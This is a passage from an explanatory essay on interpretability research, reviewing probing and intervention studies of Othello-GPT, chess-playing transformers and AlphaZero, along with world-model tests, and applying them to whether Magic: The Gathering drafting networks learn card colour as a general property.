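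The linear probe's error for black and white also fits this explanation. Li and colleagues mention that always guessing "empty" is wrong for 47% of squares, so on average 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that recognised empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong for half of the discs, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probe's errors on the trained network ranged from 20.4% to 23.1%.

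"Mine" and "yours" are also more convenient for predicting legal moves because the same rule then applies to both players: a move is legal if it starts a line of your discs that ends in one of mine. With black and white, the network would need two versions. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier moves, used only one player's moves.

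Because the new probe was linear, Nanda and colleagues could intervene by adding a fixed direction at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the more complicated method. Erasing a disc, which never happens in a real game, reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Othello-GPT therefore uses a hidden property closely related to disc colour, but not disc colour as people name it. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Someone who tried only a linear probe for black and white would have concluded that the network hardly tracked the discs.

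A drafting network is unlikely to produce exactly the same surprise. Swapping black and white throughout an Othello game doesn't change which squares are legal, so the network doesn't need to encode which player is black. But a drafter should take different cards if blue and red are swapped in its pool. Witten's network scores each card with a fixed row of W₃, so its last hidden layer must contain something that raises the scores of blue cards in particular. This might be a preference for certain colour pairs, which a probe for single colours would capture only in part.

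Othello-GPT's moves also depend on more than its record of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates this record and then derives the legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues checked this order by comparing the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest at which the network's top moves were all legal. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves sometimes came first, and increasingly often as the game went on. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal, so a simpler method may suffice. However, flipping discs in the network's record after the thirtieth move still had the right effect, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network seems to combine several methods, possibly including many local rules.

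### Later tests of the Othello result

High probe accuracy can be misleading if most of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a simplified board on which each disc keeps the colour of the player who placed it. Filling in this board requires only the list of moves. Judging from the paper's figures, the simplified board matches the real one on about 80% of squares.

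The linear probe for black and white reached only 74.5%, below the simplified board's score. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 98.6%, closing 92% of the gap between the simplified board's score and 100%. The network therefore keeps track of which discs have changed colour, but it had to work out less of the board than 98.6% suggests.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid probes. They trained seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1% of each model's predicted moves were illegal. They then looked for a linear map from one model's internal numbers to another's. They argue that if different models arrive at similar numbers, they have probably all learned the layout of the board.

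After the mapping, the similarity between pairs of models ranged from about 69% to 97%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had trained on only 20,000 games each. On the random games, 24% to 38% of the moves predicted by models trained on that many games were illegal, so the models are unlikely to have had an accurate record of the board. They might resemble each other for simpler reasons, such as counting the moves played. The highest score is also puzzling, because it came from a method that was not given the matching positions, while a method that was given them reached only 79% for the same two models. Yuan and Søgaard made no interventions, so their results do not show whether the models use what they share.

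*MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the interventions on networks trained on games played under more than one set of rules. A probe for positions from one variant could edit positions from another almost as well as the correct probe could, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. An intervention can therefore succeed with a direction that is somewhat wrong. In Magic, an intervention on blue could likewise succeed even if the network encodes "goes into the blue-black deck" instead.

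Scoring an edited network against both the old and the new board helps distinguish a successful edit from one that merely confuses the network. Confusion would lower agreement with the old board without producing good agreement with the new one. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) is designed to make this comparison. It flips one disc after a 20-move opening, under several variants of the rules, and compares the network's predictions with the legal moves before and after the flip.

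### Chess from written games

Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues' methods worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that there had been too few such games, about 130,000, and turned to chess, where far more are available. A shortage of games may matter less for Witten's network, which learned from only 2,130 drafts, because a card's colour never changes and a drafting network needs to learn it only once. Othello-GPT has to work out the state of every disc again after each move.

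Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess. They received each game as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. This gave them slightly more information than Othello-GPT had, because "Nf3" includes a letter for the knight as well as its new square. The text does not include where the knight came from or where the other pieces are. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each one differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn.

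The linear probe for each square had to distinguish 13 possibilities: an empty square, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Like Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen labelled the pieces as "mine" or "yours". On games that neither the network nor the probe had trained on, the best probe was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when probing an untrained network of the same size.

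Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as the pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the network's internal activations. The written game given to the network stayed the same. The network then produced five moves, and Karvonen checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Across 5,000 positions, the larger network's share of legal moves on this altered board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

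That increase alone does not show that the network treated the square as empty. Most other moves remain legal when a piece disappears, so a network that had only stopped moving the pawn would also score well. However, only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, 6.6 points fewer than on the altered board. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example when a queen moved to the vacant square. So the edit affected more than the deleted piece's own moves. As a side effect, it made the probe's readings for other pawns less distinct.

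Karvonen also studied the players' skill, which is a better parallel to colour in Magic than the board position is. The position follows from the moves and the rules, but skill affects which moves players choose, much as colour affects which cards people take. The networks never received the players' Elo ratings, which measure skill. A linear probe on the larger network could still tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

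To change the skill, Karvonen averaged the network's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the result to the network's internal numbers should make it play better, and subtracting it should make it play worse. These are the results against the weakest level of Stockfish, a conventional chess program:

| Network and starting position | Win rate without edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
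|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The falls in win rate are less informative than the rises because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse, although over 98% of the edited networks' moves were still legal. The large improvement after random moves is much harder to explain as a side effect. Karvonen suggests that the network infers from the random moves that the players are weak and then imitates weak players. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low in skill. Adding the skill direction appears to correct this estimate, and the network then plays closer to its real ability.

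### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network receives grids that mark where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, so it has to infer which features of a position matter but not where the pieces are. The network predicts the result of the game and how promising each move is. A search procedure uses these predictions to look ahead, and the network trains on the resulting games.

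McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether these features resemble human ones. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took other concepts from Stockfish, such as its scores for king safety and piece mobility, and wrote 116 of their own. They then fitted linear probes at every layer and at many stages of training, using positions from human games.

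For many concepts, the probes were more accurate on AlphaZero's internal layers than on its raw input. Since no layer can add information about the position, the network had evidently put the existing information into a form that is easier for the probes to read. The concepts also became important in a plausible order. Early in training, the value of the remaining pieces best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, while king safety and mobility became important later.

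These results show that a network can develop recognisable human concepts without human labels or even human examples, but not that AlphaZero uses those concepts. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people had not defined beforehand. It kept those that could be taught to another program, and four leading grandmasters studied examples of them. This shows that the concepts contain useful information about chess, but not what AlphaZero does with them.

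The following table compares these networks with Witten's:

| Network | What it received | What it had to infer | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Numbers of the squares played | Which squares are empty and whose discs are on the others | Flipping or erasing discs |
| Karvonen's chess networks | Written moves | The position and the players' skill | Removing pieces, changing skill |
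| AlphaZero | The position | Which features help to win | None in McGrath and colleagues' probing |
| Witten's drafting network | Numbers of the cards in the pack and pool | Which cards people take together | None reported |

### Could an intervention find anything one looks for?

A general objection to such experiments is that a flexible enough method might find a property in any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for causal abstraction, a formal theory of interventions. The researcher proposes an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps and tests whether the network carries it out. For example, an algorithm for drafting might first determine the main colour of the pool and then choose the strongest card of that colour.

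The test uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a layer's numbers into a new list of the same length. Some entries of the new list are supposed to hold the intermediate result, here the main colour. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, for example a blue pool and a red pool, and applies φ to the layer's numbers from each run. The researcher then copies the colour entries of the red list into the blue one, reverses φ, and lets the network finish. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the network should now choose the strongest red card from the blue player's pack. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree.

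Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that does the task. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different internal numbers and that every possible output can be reached from every layer. Roughly speaking, φ can then act as an enormous lookup table that identifies both inputs from their internal numbers and supplies whatever numbers will make the network produce the algorithm's answer. In that case φ would be carrying out the whole algorithm, and the network could be doing something entirely different.

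In practice, the network did not even need to be able to do the task. One test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible φ, the accuracy was 100% even for language models with random weights. In another task, which is to judge whether two pairs of items are of the same kind (equal items in both, or unequal items in both), random networks reached over 80%.

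This is a serious problem for interventions that use flexible maps, but it affects the Othello and chess results much less. Karvonen, like Nanda and colleagues, only added fixed directions, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply if φ has to be linear. In their language experiment, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own ability. Linear maps are not completely reliable either, since they were sometimes more accurate than the network, which suggests that they had learned some of the task.

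The researchers also obtained their maps differently. Sutter and colleagues trained φ to make the network's output agree with the algorithm's after each swap. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, with no information about how an edit would affect the next move, so the predicted change in legal moves could have failed to appear. The Othello researchers did choose the size of the edits and the layers to edit according to what worked, but a few such settings cannot encode separate answers for a thousand positions. The same argument applies to some extent to Li and colleagues' original intervention, even though their probe was not linear.

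Testing on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map no longer worked. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues do not consider the problem solved, because their flexible maps did generalise on other test data and they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. For a drafting network, it therefore makes sense to use a simple edit and test it on cards that were not used to design the edit.

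### The same experiment with a drafting network

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on a drafting network with Witten's design. Each card in the pool adds its column of W₁ to a sum in the first layer, and all information about the pool passes through this sum. One edit is therefore enough, because later layers, unlike those in a transformer, cannot restore the original colour from elsewhere.

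Suppose the experimenter wants to turn the blue cards in a pool into red ones. Using only cards that are not in the pool, they calculate the average column of the blue cards and the average column of the red cards. Let *m* be the midpoint between these averages and *d* the direction from blue to red, scaled to length 1. Each blue card in the pool has a column *c*, which the experimenter replaces with

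c′ = c − 2 × ((c − m) · d) × d

The dot stands for the inner product. The operation moves the card from the blue side of the midpoint to the mirror-image position on the red side and leaves the rest of its column unchanged.

Adding the difference between the two averages, as Karvonen did for skill, would be simpler but would be a weaker test. It would have the same effect on the sum as adding an average red card to the pool and removing an average blue one, so even a program that had stored every pair of cards separately would start to favour red. The mirror edit, by contrast, changes a card only if its column lies away from the midpoint. If the columns have no shared arrangement by colour, a blue card that was not used to find the direction will lie close to the midpoint, and the edit will barely change it.

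No rule in drafting determines the correct pick, so the prediction has to come from the draft record. The table below shows the lifts for the invented example of five colours in a ring, with 30% of cards taken at random. The last column shows how the odds of picking a card, relative to an equally strong green card, should change if the only card in the pool is changed from blue to red.

| Card in the pack | Lift with a blue card | Lift with a red card | Predicted change in odds |
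|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.51 | 1.12 | 2.2 times higher |
| Red | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.5 times higher |
| Blue | 1.74 | 1.12 | 1.5 times lower |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.51 | 2.2 times lower |
| Green | 0.51 | 0.51 | No change |

The largest changes are in the white and black cards, because players in this example combine red with white and blue with black. An experimenter who counted only red and blue picks would miss these changes. They are also a demanding test, since an edit that only raised the scores of red cards would not produce them. There should be no effect at the first pick, when the pool is empty, and the effects should grow as the pool fills with blue cards.

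A real pool of red cards would provide a more direct comparison. The experimenter replaces each blue card in the pool with a red one that people pick about equally early, keeps the same pack, and records the network's choice. Only packs in which the replacement changes the pick are useful, because in the others the network may pick a strong card whatever the pool contains. The experimenter then measures how often, across the useful packs, the mirror edit on the original pool leads to the same new pick. Without an edit the share is always zero, because the network makes its original pick, so the baseline should be an edit of the same size in a random direction, or in a direction calculated from shuffled colour labels.

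If the mirror edit reproduces most of the new picks and the control edits do not, the network uses the first-layer property that separates blue cards from red ones. If real red cards change the picks but the edit doesn't, the network responds to the pool in a way this direction doesn't capture. The network may store the cards separately, or the two averages may come from too few cards to give an accurate direction. Repeating the edit with directions based on more or fewer cards would help distinguish these explanations, since an inaccurate direction should improve with more cards.

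## Has the network learned one general property or many separate associations?

A program can draft cards of matching colours using only a table of card pairs, as BayesBot and Witten's linear classifier probably do. A trained network might likewise have learned thousands of separate associations between pairs of cards instead of colour as one general property.

### Two programs with the same picks

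Let s(i) be the general strength of card i. One program adds a stored number T(i,j) for every card j in the pool:

score(i) = s(i) + sum over the pool of T(i,j)

With 250 cards, T has 250 × 250 = 62,500 entries. A second program gives each card two lists of five numbers, v for when it is in the pool and u for when it is a possible choice, and takes their inner product:

score(i) = s(i) + sum over the pool of u(i) · v(j)

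These lists contain only 2 × 250 × 5 = 2,500 numbers. In the simplest case, v(j) has a 1 for card j's colour and a 0 for the other four, while u(i) has the logarithm of the lift between card i's colour and each of the five. The inner product is then the number in u(i) for the colour of the pool card, j. In the example of colours in a ring, with 30% of cards taken at random, the list u for a blue card would be −0.67 for white, 0.12 for red, 0.55 for blue, 0.12 for black and −0.67 for green.

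Anyone could compute all 62,500 inner products and write them into T. The two programs would then give every card the same score in every situation, so nobody could tell them apart from their picks.

The first program can learn T(i,j) only from players who held card j, while the second combines the evidence from all blue cards because they share a description. For common pairs, both have plenty of evidence and produce nearly the same numbers, so a useful test needs pairs that appear very rarely in the record.

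### Pairs that are too rare to memorise

Guilds of Ravnica has 53 rares. If its packs are like those of Core Set 2019, each contains one rare, except that about one pack in eight has a card of the highest rarity instead. Every player opens three packs, so an average pool has 3 × 7/8, or 2.625, rares. If people took all rares equally often, a given one would be in about 5% of pools, or 105 of Witten's 2,130. If holding one rare also made no difference to whether a player took another, two given rares would share a pool in

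2,130 × (2.625/53)² ≈ 5.2

drafts. This independence assumption fails as soon as players care about colour. To correct for that, one multiplies the estimate by the pair's lift. With the lifts from the ring example, the results are:

| Colours of the two rares | Lift | Expected shared pools | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.74 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Different, but often drafted together | 1.12 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
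| Different, and seldom drafted together | 0.51 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

These ranges overlap so much that a single count is nearly useless. Two rares of the same colour would share exactly five pools about 6% of the time, compared with about 8% for two rares that players seldom combine. A program that learned each entry of T separately would get many of these pairs wrong, and if its training penalised large weights, it would hardly favour any pair over another. A program that describes each card by its colour can still make a confident prediction about two blue rares that seldom appeared together in training, because it learns their colours from the roughly 4,600 other cards in each one's pools.

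The pool in such a test must not contain common cards. If it had 20 blue commons, a table of pairs could correctly choose a blue rare, because there is enough data on how well that rare goes with each common. The experimenter would instead enter a pool of one rare, as at the second pick of a draft, and offer two other equally popular rares, only one of which matches the first rare's colour. Drafters are not yet committed to a colour at that stage, so the preference will be weak, but it can be averaged over the 1,378 pairs that 53 rares form.

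The experimenter would then compare the network's preference for each pair with the number of pools the pair shared in the training data. If the network has learned a shared property, its preference for two blue rares that shared four pools should be about as strong as for two that shared 14. If the preference instead follows these chance counts, the network has stored the individual pairs. Witten's linear classifier would be a good comparison, since it can only store pairs.

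A mixed result is quite likely, because some pairs of cards work unusually well together, and a good drafting network should learn those exceptions as well as the colours.

### Teaching one new association

An experimenter can also teach the network something new about a single card and check whether what it learns extends to other cards. Suppose the experimenter invents some picks in which players holding blue card 17 take colourless card 40, and briefly continues training on them. In the table program, this raises the entry T(40,17) and may raise the general strength of card 40, but it doesn't change the entries that link card 40 to other blue cards.

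In the program with short lists, each training step adds a small multiple ε of v(17) to u(40). With another card j in the pool, the score of card 40 therefore changes by

ε × v(17) · v(j)

If the lists are the coordinates of the colours on the pentagon, this is ε for any other blue card, 0.31ε for a red or black card, and −0.81ε for a white or green card. The network would behave as if it had learned something about blue cards in general, even though the invented picks involved only one.

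In a network with several layers, the new training will also raise card 40's score with every pool, so the experimenter should measure how much more the score rises with blue pools than with others. It would be fairer to teach the association with several blue cards instead of one and test it on the remaining blue cards, because a human who saw a single odd combination might reasonably attribute it to that card and not to its colour.

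Noroozizadeh and colleagues ran a similar test on their artificial networks of points, in which many paths lead from a centre. They taught models every direct link and, for 75% of the paths, which first step from the centre leads to the path's end point. On the remaining paths, the models chose the right first step with up to 100% accuracy, even when the end point was several links away from that step. Models with frozen embeddings, which could store the links only in a table, failed on these paths. Models that learned only the links at first and the path task later also did well on unseen paths.

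No comparable result for a drafting network seems to exist. The available evidence comes from networks trained on Othello, taxi routes and planetary orbits.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

The edits by Li, Nanda and their colleagues show that Othello-GPT uses a record of the board, but not how it computes that record. In 2024 a team that included Karvonen examined this in an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. The team concluded that the network probably combines many heuristics (rules of thumb that are usually right), each for a small part of the board, although they couldn't rule out that it also has a compact general method.

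One rule the team found applies when a player has just moved to square A4. If B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often correct, since the move may have flipped that row, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player. Later layers correct the mistake. They also saw the network's estimate for a square rise and fall from layer to layer, as expected if it were adding up rules that sometimes conflict.

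The step from board to legal moves looked similar. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. The team found 610 units that were active almost exactly when one of a small group of these patterns was present. Units in three of the layers, each tied to a single move, covered 75.2% of all the patterns. When the team switched off such units in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average, and the probabilities of other moves barely changed. Units in the last layer suppressed their moves, since switching them off raised the probability by 15%.

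Othello-GPT therefore seems to lack a single rule for legal moves that it applies everywhere on the board. A commenter on the report doubted that a transformer of this size could have one. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. But a layer finishes the board for an earlier move too late to use it in working out the current one. The network also has to check all the squares at once, so it needs a copy of the rule for each. The team remarked that the network may be much too large for the task, and that a smaller one might have to learn a more economical method.

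More recent work has found shared structure in the same network. The usual probes treat "D4 is mine" and "E5 is mine" as unrelated directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that these directions can be built by combining a list of numbers for the square with a list for its state. With 64 squares and three states, 67 lists and a common way of combining them replace 192 separate descriptions. So the network may keep a fairly orderly record of the board even though it computes that record with many untidy rules.

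### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that legal moves are weak evidence of such a record. Their example is a simplified game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, yet if each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may also allow the same next moves, with differences in what is legal appearing only many moves later.

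The researchers therefore compare longer continuations. In the test they call "compression", two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should allow the same continuations. In the test they call "distinction", sequences that lead to different positions should allow different continuations. They count a continuation as allowed if the network gives every step a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to transformers trained on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks received the two end points and a list of directions such as "east" and "north", but no map. Some trained on shortest routes and others on random walks. They also tested two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks, one trained on championship games and one on random legal games. In a further test, they replaced some of a network's turns or moves with other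 legal ones and checked whether it still completed a valid route or game.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid without detours | Valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

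The network trained on shortest routes usually found the true shortest route between new pairs of points, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection in 91% of cases. But with one detour per hundred turns, only 69% of its routes were valid. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random walks, and had to add streets that run in impossible directions or cross over others. When they put the same share of errors into correct routes at random, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

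The compression test is strict, because a pair of sequences fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations disagrees. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the network trained on random walks scored 100% instead of 50%. The test may also be partly unfair for human games. Players of different strength may reach the same board by different orders of moves, so treating those cases differently can help a network predict what people will play. But this can't explain why the championship network failed to finish valid games after detours.

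Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on all of these tests, and Karvonen's team described a network trained on such games as a bag of heuristics. A large collection of local rules can therefore track the board accurately even in unusual games.

The training data seem to have mattered a great deal. Championship games and efficient routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict them with associations that fail elsewhere. Human drafts are also limited, since few people build a pool with nine cards of each colour. The compression test could be applied to a drafting network by replacing each blue card in a pool with another blue card of similar strength. If the network has learned colour as a general property, its picks should stay much the same, even if people would rarely draft the new pool.

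### Planets and new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a more general version of the test in which an experimenter teaches the network something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation in held-out orbits. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which can be calculated with Newton's law from the masses and distances. If the network had organised its knowledge of orbits around those quantities, it should have needed only a few examples to learn the force.

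The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a formula-searching program to summarise the predictions for five samples of solar systems, and it produced five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, and did not include distance. The program found the correct law each time when it used predictions from a simple comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

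For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and looked at its labels for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that organises games by their boards should give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same board, and often different labels if they don't. The paper scores each of these from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect):

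| Network | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Mamba, trained on Othello | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Training on Othello made Mamba, another type of network for sequences, better at recognising when two boards were the same but worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer also got worse at telling different boards apart, and it got no better at recognising identical ones. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which likely explains these results. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal.

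These results seem to conflict with Othello-GPT's near-perfect scores on the 2024 tests, but both could be right. A network may represent the board accurately to predict moves without relying on that representation when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. The networks in this study were also different from Othello-GPT and may have been weaker. The paper states in one place that their top moves were legal about 90% of the time and in another nearly 100%, whereas Othello-GPT hardly ever predicted an illegal move. The labels also concerned only openings of up to ten moves.

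A version for drafting would be easy to set up. The experimenter would assign 0 or 1 to each of the five colours at random, train the network on a few labelled cards, and check whether it gives the other cards their colour's label. Unlike a linear probe, this test would not depend on exactly how the network encodes colour.

### How the choice of training affects the answer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure on orbits largely to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code. These codes were arbitrary, like Magic's card numbers, so the network had to learn from the orbits which codes stood for neighbouring intervals. It learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of true position from its embeddings explained 86% of the variation, which is too imprecise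 for calculating a force that depends on distance.

In a simpler task with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how such a map improves. If V is the number of codes, D the amount of training data and R² the share of variation explained, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

More codes therefore require more data. A Magic set with 250 cards needs much less than 7,000 intervals do, but Witten's record is also far smaller than the orbit data, which has 20 billion codes.

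They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training. A network given the last 100 positions still did not encode force precisely, but a linear probe could recover the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998). For a network given only the last two positions, the probe could recover force with an R² of about 0.999 but the ellipse with only about 0.9. The network given 100 positions predicted better.

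Both networks had found a general property of the orbit. Johannes Kepler described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force, and astronomers could predict the planets' positions very well using only Kepler's ellipses. So a network that fails a test for force may have learned a different general property instead of a collection of unrelated facts. Similarly, a drafting network that fails a test for colour may have learned another general property, such as the type of deck each card belongs in.

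The result for two positions is not very surprising, because for short time steps the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network given only those two positions can hardly predict well without computing something like that term. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and a simplified set of orbits. They showed that the network encodes the force, but not that it would apply the force to a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

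### When many rules amount to one property

Even if a drafting network learns colour, it must memorise the colour of each of the 250 cards separately. Only then can it generalise, by treating all the cards it has marked as blue in the same way.

The network might mark blue cards untidily. One unit in the first layer might respond to cards 17, 40 and 88, and another to 40, 112 and 203, with some red cards included by mistake. If these units push the next layer in a common direction, and that direction raises the scores of blue cards, the network has a working colour variable. Someone who listed the units one by one would still see a bag of heuristics. But the network would pass both the rare-pair test and the teaching test, which a table of pairs would fail.

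A network's use of shortcuts doesn't show that it lacks the general property, because people use shortcuts too. Draftsim's users could rely on expert ratings, and anyone can learn that two particular cards work well together without thinking about their costs. Similarly, a driver who has memorised one route to work may get lost when a road is closed but still understand what streets are.

A human drafter who relies on ratings can handle two rares he has never seen together, because their colours are printed on the cards. A network trained on card numbers can do this only if it has learned from other picks what the two cards have in common.

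## What about colour can co-occurrence not supply?

A network trained on card numbers can learn about a card only from picks that involve it. It has no information about a card that nobody has drafted yet, even if any player can see a blue mana symbol on it. Even for familiar cards, the record of picks doesn't include the names of the colours or the reason cards of one colour go together.

### Cards without a record

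Witten's network has no place for a new card. Adding one would require two more columns in W₁ and one more row in W₃, all random at first. Reserving a 251st position before training would not help. Training changes a column of W₁ only if its input is sometimes nonzero, so the columns for an absent card would stay random. The row of W₃ would change for the worse, because the softmax spreads probability over all cards, including those not in the pack, and training would reduce the share of any card nobody took. When the new card appeared, the network would hardly ever pick it, however good it was.

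New sets come out every few months, and Ward notes that public records of how people draft them appear about two weeks later. Until then, nobody can train a model of this kind for the new set.

A network can accept unseen cards if its input describes them. In their 2024 experiment, Bertram and colleagues trained several networks on drafts of Kamigawa: Neon Dynasty and changed only the description of the cards. They then measured agreement with human picks on new drafts of the same set and on drafts of other sets:

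| Description of each card | Same set | Unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 67.80% | No input possible |
| Random numbers | 67.87% | 23.79% |
| Compressed image | 68.09% | 31.10% |
| Printed features and text | 67.76% | 33.57% |
| Features, text and image | 67.81% | 35.59% |
| Usage statistics | 64.73% | 42.14% |
| Features, text, image and usage statistics | 68.00% | 42.87% |

The random description is a list of 1,024 numbers, generated once for each card. It contains no more information about the card than a one-hot code does, but a new list can always be generated for a new card. If the numbers are centred on zero, two lists typically have a similarity of about 0.03, on a scale where identical lists score 1. The network can therefore tell the familiar cards apart and learn everything else about them from the picks. A new card's list resembles none of the old ones, so the network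 can't apply what it has learned to that card. Guessing would match about 22% of human picks, and Bertram and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to picks that are missing from some of the data.

The highest figure for unseen sets depends on usage statistics, which don't exist when a set is released. These are 16 numbers per card, such as how often people pick it and how often they win with it, and they come from human play with the supposedly unseen set. Without them, the best result is 35.59%.

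Images worked almost as well as the printed features, which surprised Bertram and colleagues. They suspect that a network trained on only one set relies on shallow features such as colour, which is easy to recognise in a picture. If so, much of the gain over guessing came from matching the colours of new cards to the pool. They did not test this, but one could easily count how many of the network's picks in unseen sets match the pool's main colours.

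Training on more sets helped considerably. Bertram and colleagues trained the network with the fullest card descriptions on 75 million picks from 13 sets containing 2,990 different cards. It matched 55.44% of human picks in The Brothers' War, a set they had left out, and 62.27% after further training on that set's drafts. Before the further training, the network had already achieved about five sixths of this final improvement over guessing, although it still received usage statistics for the new cards.

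A plot of this network's embeddings shows the cards of The Brothers' War clustered by colour, much as those of the familiar sets are. This is weaker evidence than the earlier SiameseBot plot, because the input already included each card's colour, both as a printed feature and in the image. The clusters show that the network kept this information, which was probably useful to it, but not that it could have found the colours by itself.

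### Models that receive the colours

Ward's DraftFM works without usage statistics. It describes each card by 775 numbers from public card data. Of these, 23 concern the card's mana cost and colours, and another 384 summarise its type and rules text. Ward replaced the card's name in that text so that the model could not use it to recognise the card. The model has no weights for individual cards and processes old and new cards in the same way.

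Ward trained DraftFM on 149 million picks from 29 sets. On new drafts of those sets, it matched 68.6% of human picks. It matched 50.8% in The Brothers' War, 60.4% in Magic: Foundations and 56.7% in Marvel Super Heroes, which were not in its training data. Ward warns that these last three figures are somewhat optimistic, because he used the same sets to choose the size of the network. Some of their cards are also reprints from the training sets. The open-source program *MTG Draft Assistant*, which also works from card text and features, shows a similar drop, from 68.26% on its training sets to 50.49% and 51.50% on two sets that its developer left out.

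DraftFM's design makes it easy to apply a general rule about colour to new cards. It turns the pool into a list of numbers and does the same for each card in the pack. The part of the network that scores a card receives both lists and their entry-by-entry product. Suppose training makes one entry high for blue cards and for pools with many blue cards. The product of these entries will then be high only if the card is blue and the pool has many blue cards. This also works for a new card, because the model calculates the card's entry from its description.

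DraftFM therefore has to learn how to use colours, but not which cards share a colour. Witten's network had to learn both from the picks, so DraftFM's results don't help to decide whether a network like Witten's can discover colours without labels.

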